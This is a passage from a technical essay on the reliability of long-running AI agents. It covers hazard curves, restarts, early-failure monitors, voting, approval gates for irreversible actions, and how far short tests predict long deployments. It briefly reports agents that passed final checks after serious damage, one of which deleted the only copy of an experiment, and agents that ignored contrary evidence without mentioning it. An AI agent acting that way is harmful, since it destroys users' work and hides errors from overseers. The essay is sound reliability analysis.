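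These large gains and losses assume that a handover loses nothing essential. If each handover had a 5% chance of losing something essential, hourly restarts would give the agent with k = 2 a success rate of 49% instead of 71%. Restarting every half-hour would give 39%, because the extra handovers would cause more failures than the shorter runs prevented.

### The cause matters as much as the shape

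The restart table treats the hazard as a property of the run. If it has another cause, the same hazard curve can lead to very different results. The next table compares four causes for the same 8-hour job, again with a free handover. The second row uses the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks.

| Why the hazard changes | Pooled hazard | Never restarted | Restarted every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
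| The agent gets to know the job as it works | Falls | 35% | 9% |
| Some tasks are easy and others are hard | Falls | 25% | 25% |
| The context fills with clutter | Rises | 6% | 71% |
| The later hours of work are harder | Rises | 6% | 6% |

In the second row, each task has a constant hazard, so restarts make no difference. An engineer who mistook the pooled curve for the hazard of a single run would expect hourly restarts to cut success from 25% to 6%. In the fourth row, the restarted run faces the same difficult work that the original run would have faced.

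When some tasks are easy and others hard, the operator can use the first hour to judge which kind the task is. If a run fails in its first hour, there is an 86% chance that the task is hard. A second attempt at the 8-hour task would then succeed only about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for a task the agent hasn't tried, so the operator would do better to spend the computing time on a different task. If the run survives its first hour, the task is more likely to be easy, and that remains true if the operator restarts the run.

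The first row depends on what the handover includes. An agent that has learnt how a program works could write that down for its successor, which would start with a lower risk of failure than a new run.

### Do early warning signs pick out bad runs?

Several groups have trained monitors to predict from the start of a run whether it will fail. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and published monitors often reach 0.85 to 0.94.

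Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that such monitors mostly detect hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores the runs and always rates the second task as riskier scores 0.90 across both tasks, but only 0.5 within each task, because it can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

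The same thing happens on a large scale. In data sets with repeated runs of the same tasks, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between different tasks or different models. On about 80,000 runs of SWE-agent, a predictor that knew only each task's failure rate for each model scored 0.945 overall. A monitor that read the runs did much worse at the job an operator would want it for, telling failed from successful runs when the task and model were the same:

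| Turns the monitor had seen | Score within a task |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.65 |

These agents used Llama-3 models. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the prediction score within a task stayed at about 0.5 from turn 2 to turn 20. In a third data set with 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model, with a score of 0.83, while the prediction scores for the two strongest were below 0.5. Probes of the models' internal activity did little better than guessing in the first ten turns.

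Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor scored at least 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, depending on the budget, but real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing tasks well helped far more. With a budget of 2 million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the researchers used another model's results to choose its tasks, and 53 when it tried the tasks in turn.

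This advantage comes partly from information an operator may not have. The researchers knew the average number of tokens each task would take, and mostly the same tasks were hard for both models. In another data set, where the models and settings were less alike, using borrowed success rates worked less well than starting with no information.

An early signal may be weak because the fatal error hasn't happened yet, in which case the hazard rises later in the run. It may also be weak because the error has already happened in a form the monitor can't detect, in which case the hazard was high early on.

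Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, favours the first explanation. He studied 22 models that each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times, and focused on cases where the same model both passed and failed the same task. For each task he listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Failed and successful runs matched it about equally well through the first half, and a clear gap appeared only near the end. A call to a tool outside the list made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

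This is good evidence that deviations build on one another, but weaker evidence that the early part of a run is safe. Lee compared only the names of the tools, so an agent that used the right tool to read the wrong file in its first minute would not count as deviating. Runs also have little chance to differ from one another after only a few calls.

Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that matched the list worst, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tested this. The estimate covers only tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which an operator can't identify from a single run. It also assumes that restarted runs would match the list as well as successful ones did.

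An operator also doesn't usually know when a run is three quarters done. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that knowing how far along a run is can affect a monitor's score. One monitor scored 0.63 when they placed its check a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when they placed it at a fixed turn that gave the monitor a similar amount to read. The higher score came largely from information about how long the run would last.

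### What restarts did for coding agents

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that stops programming runs and starts new ones. A small language model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and estimates whether the run will fail. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, because those are too noisy. The researchers can adjust how readily it stops runs by choosing what share of successful runs it may stop by mistake.

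At a cautious setting of 5%, the monitor caught 30.5% of the failing runs of Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. So a monitor can save money even if it is too weak to improve the success rate, as long as the operator accepts losing some good runs.

The aggressive setting of 25% shows what false alarms cost. Out of every 100 runs, the monitor stopped about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The researchers compared two ways to restart them. In a cold restart, the new run began from nothing. In the other, the new run had an empty context but could inspect the old run's edits to the code and choose whether to apply them. Their percentages work out as follows:

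| Per 100 runs | Cold restart | Empty context, old edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs lost | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Final success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

The cold restart, which discarded the edits, turned only slightly more failures into successes than successes into failures. Most of the benefit of keeping the edits came from false alarms, where the run was already heading for a correct answer and the restarted run could build on its work. The other two models in the test, one smaller and one larger, also gained more from restarts that kept the edits than from cold ones.

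The test set had only 100 tasks, with five runs each, so a gain of 5.2 points is 26 runs. The second method also used more tokens, partly because it let the old run continue after the alarm until the agent had finished its current edits. The result doesn't establish that cluttered contexts cause failures, because a stopped run got a new budget as well as an empty context, and the extra attempt could explain some of the gain. A cleaner test would give two agents the same files and remaining budget, one with its old context and the other with an empty context.

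Correcting an agent without stopping it can also do harm. In the same tests, advice from a stronger model raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the more capable Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. An operator therefore has to allow for the harm an interruption can do, even when the run continues.

### When to look during a run

An operator who can afford only a few checks has to choose when to make them. One simple rule is to space them so that a run that passes one check always has the same chance of failing before the next, which means dividing the cumulative hazard into equal parts. With a constant hazard, the checks are evenly spaced. For four checks on an 8-hour job, the last one on the finished work, the times are:

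| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 | 0 h 48 min | 2 h 31 min | 4 h 57 min | 8 h |
| k = 1 | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h |
| k = 2 | 4 h | 5 h 39 min | 6 h 56 min | 8 h |

But many errors enter early in a run and become visible only near the end, so the right schedule depends on what the check can detect. Checks that detect only crashes, loops and wrong answers should be timed to the hazard of visible failure, which may rise. Checks of the agent's plan, and of its claims against the evidence, should be timed to the hazard of the original error. For example, if the agent misreads the instructions in the first hour, testing the program can't reveal the mistake until the agent has written it.

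Evidence that could expose an error is often available early. In 32 of the 68 failed runs where Wang, Wen and colleagues found evidence against the error, that evidence was already present when the error occurred. In 41 of the 68, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it. Claude judged from the study's records that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs, twice as many as restoring the agent's earlier state would have fixed. Nobody reran the agents with a reviewer, and the study can't be used to estimate how many good runs a reviewer would have interrupted.

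### A million steps without an error

A run can also be checked at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go failed almost every time with more than about six disks.

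For each move, their system makes several independent calls to the model GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because the reasoning in such replies is often confused. The system made every move correctly.

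If each call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree on one alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of d votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If a call is wrong once in a thousand times, the chance of making a million correct moves with one call per move is effectively zero. If the agent instead repeats the call for each move until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

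This is the limiting case of the restart table, with a new run at every step. No call carries a long context, so a growing context can't raise the hazard. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per step stayed about the same for puzzles with more disks. Restarts alone would have left a constant risk at every step, far too high for a million steps, but voting reduced it.

Voting works only if the calls rarely make the same mistake. In a trial, the model attempted each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, independently, and got no move wrong both times. In the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of votes because the model kept getting it wrong. Discarding suspicious replies mattered mainly for moves like that one, where several calls tended to go wrong together.

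The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. The position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs, so the free handover in the restart table is realistic here. Votes are easy to count because it is clear whether two calls name the same move. The researchers could also discard a wrong answer and lose only the tokens used to produce it, since no disk moved until the vote was over. An agent repairing a large program has to discover its steps as it goes, and two good repairs may look very different. Its operator might still use the method for parts of the job with a clear right answer, such as copying figures between files.

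### Acts that nobody can undo

All these calculations count a failed run as one lost job. Some mistakes cost far more, and then the size of the loss can matter more than how the hazard changes during the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 0.01% chance per hour of deleting a database whose loss would cost $1,000,000. The expected loss is $100 per hour, so a monitor that blocks nine out of ten such deletions saves $90 per hour on average. If the monitor costs $5 per hour, it is worth keeping on throughout, because it would still save $9 per hour if the hazard fell to a tenth of its starting value.

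An action that can't be undone has to be checked before the agent takes it. An hourly review could find a deleted database up to an hour too late, and restarting the agent wouldn't bring it back. A restart can also add to the damage, since the new run may repeat a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique key, so that a bank can ignore the second copy. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request anew each time, so the second request may be worded differently and have a different key.

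Their failed runs offer little evidence on how often this happens, because in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system. But an operator can list the actions that can't be reversed, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers, without knowing how the failure rate changes during a run. Requiring approval for each of these actions works equally well early and late in a run, and leaves the remaining checks for mistakes that the agent can still repair.

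## How far can short tests vouch for a long deployment?

Short tests are safe evidence about a long deployment only if the hazard doesn't rise as the agent runs and the test runs fail independently. Engineers who add up test hours usually assume a constant hazard. Without that assumption, an agent that fails 1% of its one-hour runs could have an 85% chance of completing 100 hours of work, or almost no chance.

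### Adding up test hours

A manufacturer that wants to know how long its pumps last usually can't wait for all of them to fail, so it runs many at once, adds up their running hours, and divides by the number of failures. If 20 pumps run for a total of 10,000 hours and 10 of them fail, the estimated mean life is 1,000 hours.

Epstein and Sobel (1953), in *Life Testing*, showed that for certain lifetime distributions, testing many units and stopping after a set number of failures is as accurate as testing only that number of units until all have failed, and much faster. With a constant hazard and a mean life of 1,000 hours, 10 failures take 2,929 hours on average in a test of 10 pumps, but only 669 hours in a test of 20. The US Department of Defense put the constant-hazard version into a handbook, and it became widely used, according to Barlow and Proschan (1966) in *Exponential Life Test Procedures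 when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*.

The method works because the exponential curve has a constant hazard. If that hazard is λ, the likelihood of a test record with r failures in T total hours is λ^r × exp(−λT). This depends only on the number of failures and the total hours, so it doesn't matter which units ran those hours or how old they were.

### When do 300 one-hour runs equal one 300-hour run?

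Suppose n independent runs last u hours each. Each run gets through with probability exp(−H(u)), so all of them get through with probability exp(−n × H(u)). A single run of n × u hours gets through with probability exp(−H(n × u)). The two tests are equally hard to pass only if

H(n × u) = n × H(u)

For 300 one-hour runs and one 300-hour run, this means that H(300) = 300 × H(1), so the average hazard over 300 hours must equal the average over the first hour. A hazard that fell and later rose could meet that condition by coincidence. But adding up hours as a general rule requires H(n × u) = n × H(u) for every n and u. This is equivalent to S(n × u) = S(u)^n, which holds for every n and u only if the survival curve is exponential, meaning that the hazard is constant.

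As with hourly restarts, the 300 short runs together have about 10 times the cumulative hazard of the long run if k = 0.6, but only 1/300 of it if k = 2.

### When the hazard isn't constant

Marvin Zelen and Mary Dannemiller examined this problem in 1961. Barlow and Proschan recount one of Zelen and Dannemiller's examples, in which 28 units ran until 14 had failed, to test whether the mean life was at least 1,000 hours. When the units' lifetimes followed a Weibull distribution with a rising failure rate, the test was likely to accept units with a mean life well below 1,000 hours.

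Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 28 units fail at almost exactly 340 hours. By the 14th failure they have worked about 9,520 hours in total, and dividing by 14 gives an estimated mean life of 680 hours. The pass mark in this test is about 676 hours, to allow for bad luck among good units, so the whole batch passes, although it lasts about a third as long as it should. The 14 units that haven't yet failed add 340 hours each to the total, and the calculation treats them as good as new when they are about to fail.

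Barlow and Proschan proved that the estimated mean life is on average too high if the hazard rises and too low if it falls. In one of the plans they analysed, the tester runs each unit until it fails or a fixed time has passed, then replaces it with a new one. This plan closely resembles a series of short agent runs. Barlow and Proschan also note that a test has to run longer than the promised life to protect the buyer against a rising hazard.

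### From 1 hour to 100 hours

An agent that fails 1% of its one-hour runs has a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, at hour 1. Under a Weibull curve, the cumulative hazard at hour 100 is 100^k times as large:

| | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard at hour 100 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Chance of completing 100 hours | 85% | 37% | practically nil |
| Mean time to failure, from adding up test hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
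| Actual mean time to failure | 3,200 hours | 100 hours | 9 hours |

More one-hour runs would measure the 1% more precisely but would not help to choose between the columns.

The error reverses when someone uses long runs to predict short ones. Suppose an agent completes 37% of its 100-hour runs, and its developer assumes a constant hazard and promises 99% success on one-hour jobs. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the agent will fail only about 1 job in 10,000. If it falls with k = 0.6, the agent will fail about 6% of them, so the developer has overestimated its success, whereas the same assumption would underestimate success on long jobs if it were applied to short tests.

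### What 300 runs without a failure establish

Now suppose that the agent completes 300 one-hour runs without a single failure. If its true chance of failing a run is p, it has a chance of (1 − p)^300 of producing this perfect record. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. So even with a perfect record, the failure rate could be about 1% per hour, and the figures in the previous table become lower limits. The chance of completing 100 hours could be as low as 85% if k = 0.6, 37% if k = 1, and almost zero if k = 2.

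The agent could be much better than these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a program will last another t hours after running for t₀ hours without failing. For someone with no prior opinion about the program, and assuming a constant hazard, the chance is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 300 hours without failure, that gives a 75% chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 50% chance of lasting another 300. The 75% averages over all the failure rates that could have produced the record, whereas the 37% assumes one of the highest that is still plausible.

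### The limits under a constant hazard

Even a constant hazard doesn't make very low failure rates practical to verify. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

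| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give only a very rough estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from their formula. Someone with no prior opinion who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it run that long without failing. Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence would come from that evidence. In one of their examples, testers who can run a program for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that its median life is a million hours must essentially believe that before they start.

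Most agents don't need to be that reliable. An operator who wants to show that an agent deletes a database less than once in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours without a deletion, which 1,000 agents working in parallel would accumulate in 30 hours. To show that the rate is below one deletion in 10 million hours, the same 1,000 agents would have to work for more than three years without a deletion.

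In a 2011 article looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the greater worry was now whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

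The other option is to avoid relying on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers must get any further safety from separate mechanisms. Similarly, an operator can require a person's approval before an AI agent deletes anything.

### Why an agent's test hours count for less

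The bound of 1% assumes 300 independent runs. Runs of one model share the same weights, so they share its weaknesses. Even programs that different people write separately tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are simply hard.

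The effect on the bound can be large for agents. Suppose the 300 runs are 10 runs on each of 30 tasks, and the agent always passes or always fails a given task. The test then contains only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. The lower limit on the chance of running for 100 hours without failure falls from 37% to less than 0.01% under a constant hazard, and from 85% to 21% if k = 0.6. METR's data lie between this extreme and full independence.

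Runs that start together also face the same outside conditions. Suppose an outside service changes its login page at random, about once a month, and every change stops the agent. If 300 one-hour runs all take place in the same hour, the chance that they encounter a change is about 0.14%, compared with 34% for a single 300-hour run. Even though the hazard is constant, adding up the hours of the short runs gives the wrong answer because they all sampled the same hour of the outside world.

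Short runs also never reach some of the states that cause failures in long ones. An agent may not fill its context in an hour, in which case the test would not trigger compaction. The agent would also have no month-old memory files to misread. If a Patriot battery had been restarted before each of 300 one-hour tests, its range gate would have shifted by only about 7 metres in each, so no test would have shown what happened after 20 hours.

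An agent's deployed work can also differ from the work in its test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the reliability of the same software varies considerably from one user to another. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its deployed hours on a kind of work missing from its test, with a hazard of 5% per hour on that work. This adds 0.5 to the cumulative hazard over 100 hours, so even an agent that never fails at anything else would complete only 61% of its deployments. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists as an open problem the lack of any measure of whether a set of agent tests is adequate.

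The agent may change even if the work stays the same, because its behaviour depends on a changing mix of models, tools, data sources and permissions (*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, 2026). Littlewood and Strigini faced the same difficulty with bug fixes, which can introduce new faults. Hours of testing from before a change count in full only if the change made nothing worse, and finding that out requires another long test.

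Finally, a record of no failures is reliable only if the grader catches failures when they happen. If the grader misses half of them, 300 clean results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2% per hour, and the lower limit on the chance of getting through 100 hours without a failure, under a constant hazard, drops from 37% to 14%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports runs that passed their final check after doing serious damage. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

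### Testing at full length

The simplest way to avoid assumptions about the hazard's shape is to test for as long as the deployment will last. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that an agent completes 100 hours at least 90% of the time. This is the number of independent runs the agent would have to complete without failing:

| Length of each run | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
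| 1 hour | 451 | 2,844 | about 284,000 |
| 10 hours | 114 | 285 | 2,844 |
| 100 hours | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Under a constant hazard, all three plans take between 2,800 and 2,900 hours in total, so the short runs save no computing time. They save time only if the hazard falls, which the operator would have to know already. The 29 full-length runs work whatever the shape of the hazard and take just over four days in parallel, though it would be better to stagger their start dates so they don't all cover the same four days. An agent that completes 90% of such runs has a 5% chance of passing, and one that completes 99% has a 75% chance.

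For a deployment of a year, full-length tests are rarely practical. The operator then has to extrapolate, which requires an estimate of the shape.

### A test that could estimate the shape

A test without failures gives almost no information about the shape k, which determines how failures are spread over time. If a few of the agent's 100-hour runs fail, about half of those failures will come before hour 31 for k = 0.6, hour 50 for k = 1, and hour 71 for k = 2. The standard error of the estimated k is roughly k divided by the square root of the number of failures, so it takes about 25 failures to separate 0.6 from 1 by two standard errors. If 10% of runs fail, getting 25 failures takes about 250 runs and close to 25,000 hours, nearly nine times as many as the 29-run test.

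The runs must also repeat the same tasks many times. If the 25 failures come from 25 different tasks, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall. Testers should choose the tasks and the number of repeats in advance, because dropping tasks afterwards can distort the result. In one of Zhao's worked examples for his repeated-run method, the true hazard is constant, but dropping the tasks that every model solves or no model solves makes k appear to be about 0.59. Zhao's comparison of runs from different batches suggests that testers should also launch repeats on different days.

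A run that is stopped before it fails or finishes should count only for the time it ran. Suppose that 100 runs should each last 100 hours. By hour 50, 10 have failed, and the operator stops 40 of the healthy ones to save money. Of the 50 that continue, 5 fail. Counting the 40 stopped runs as successes gives a success rate of 85%, which is too high, and leaving them out gives 75%, which is too low. The agent got through the first half in 90 of 100 runs and the second half in 45 of 50, so its chance of completing both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The risk of failure was 10% in each half, although twice as many failures came in the first. This method works only if the operator's reason for stopping the runs had nothing to do with how they were going. If the operator stopped them because they looked bad, it is safer to calculate the result twice, once counting all the stopped runs as failures and once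 as successes.

Testers also need to know when each failure happened, which is hard to establish. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, and their agreement was fairly good (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best of six leading AI models found the right step in only 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and the models did worse on longer runs. Automatic time stamps would therefore be least reliable for long runs, which matter most for working out how the failure rate changes over time. A small model the researchers trained to find the first mistake did better than the larger ones.

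Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so a test record should show when the first mistake happened, when the agent recovered, if it did, and when any failure became visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone deploying agents for hours at a time ask how long errors go undetected and how often several runs of the same task all succeed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends that benchmarks vary the length of tasks and report how performance declines.

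When few test runs last long enough to measure the failure rate late in a task, testers can start short tests from copies of long runs, much as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. Butler and Finelli recognized that if the failure rate changes over time, testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of each point of interest in its mission and test it there. They considered that hopeless at one failure in a billion, but it is feasible at 1% per hour. For example, suppose testers ran 300 one-hour tests from hour 99 of many different runs that had not yet failed. If none of the tests failed, they would bound the failure rate in hour 100 at about 1%, however the rate had changed before then. If all 300 tests started from copies of one run, the bound would apply only to that run, because the tests would share its history.
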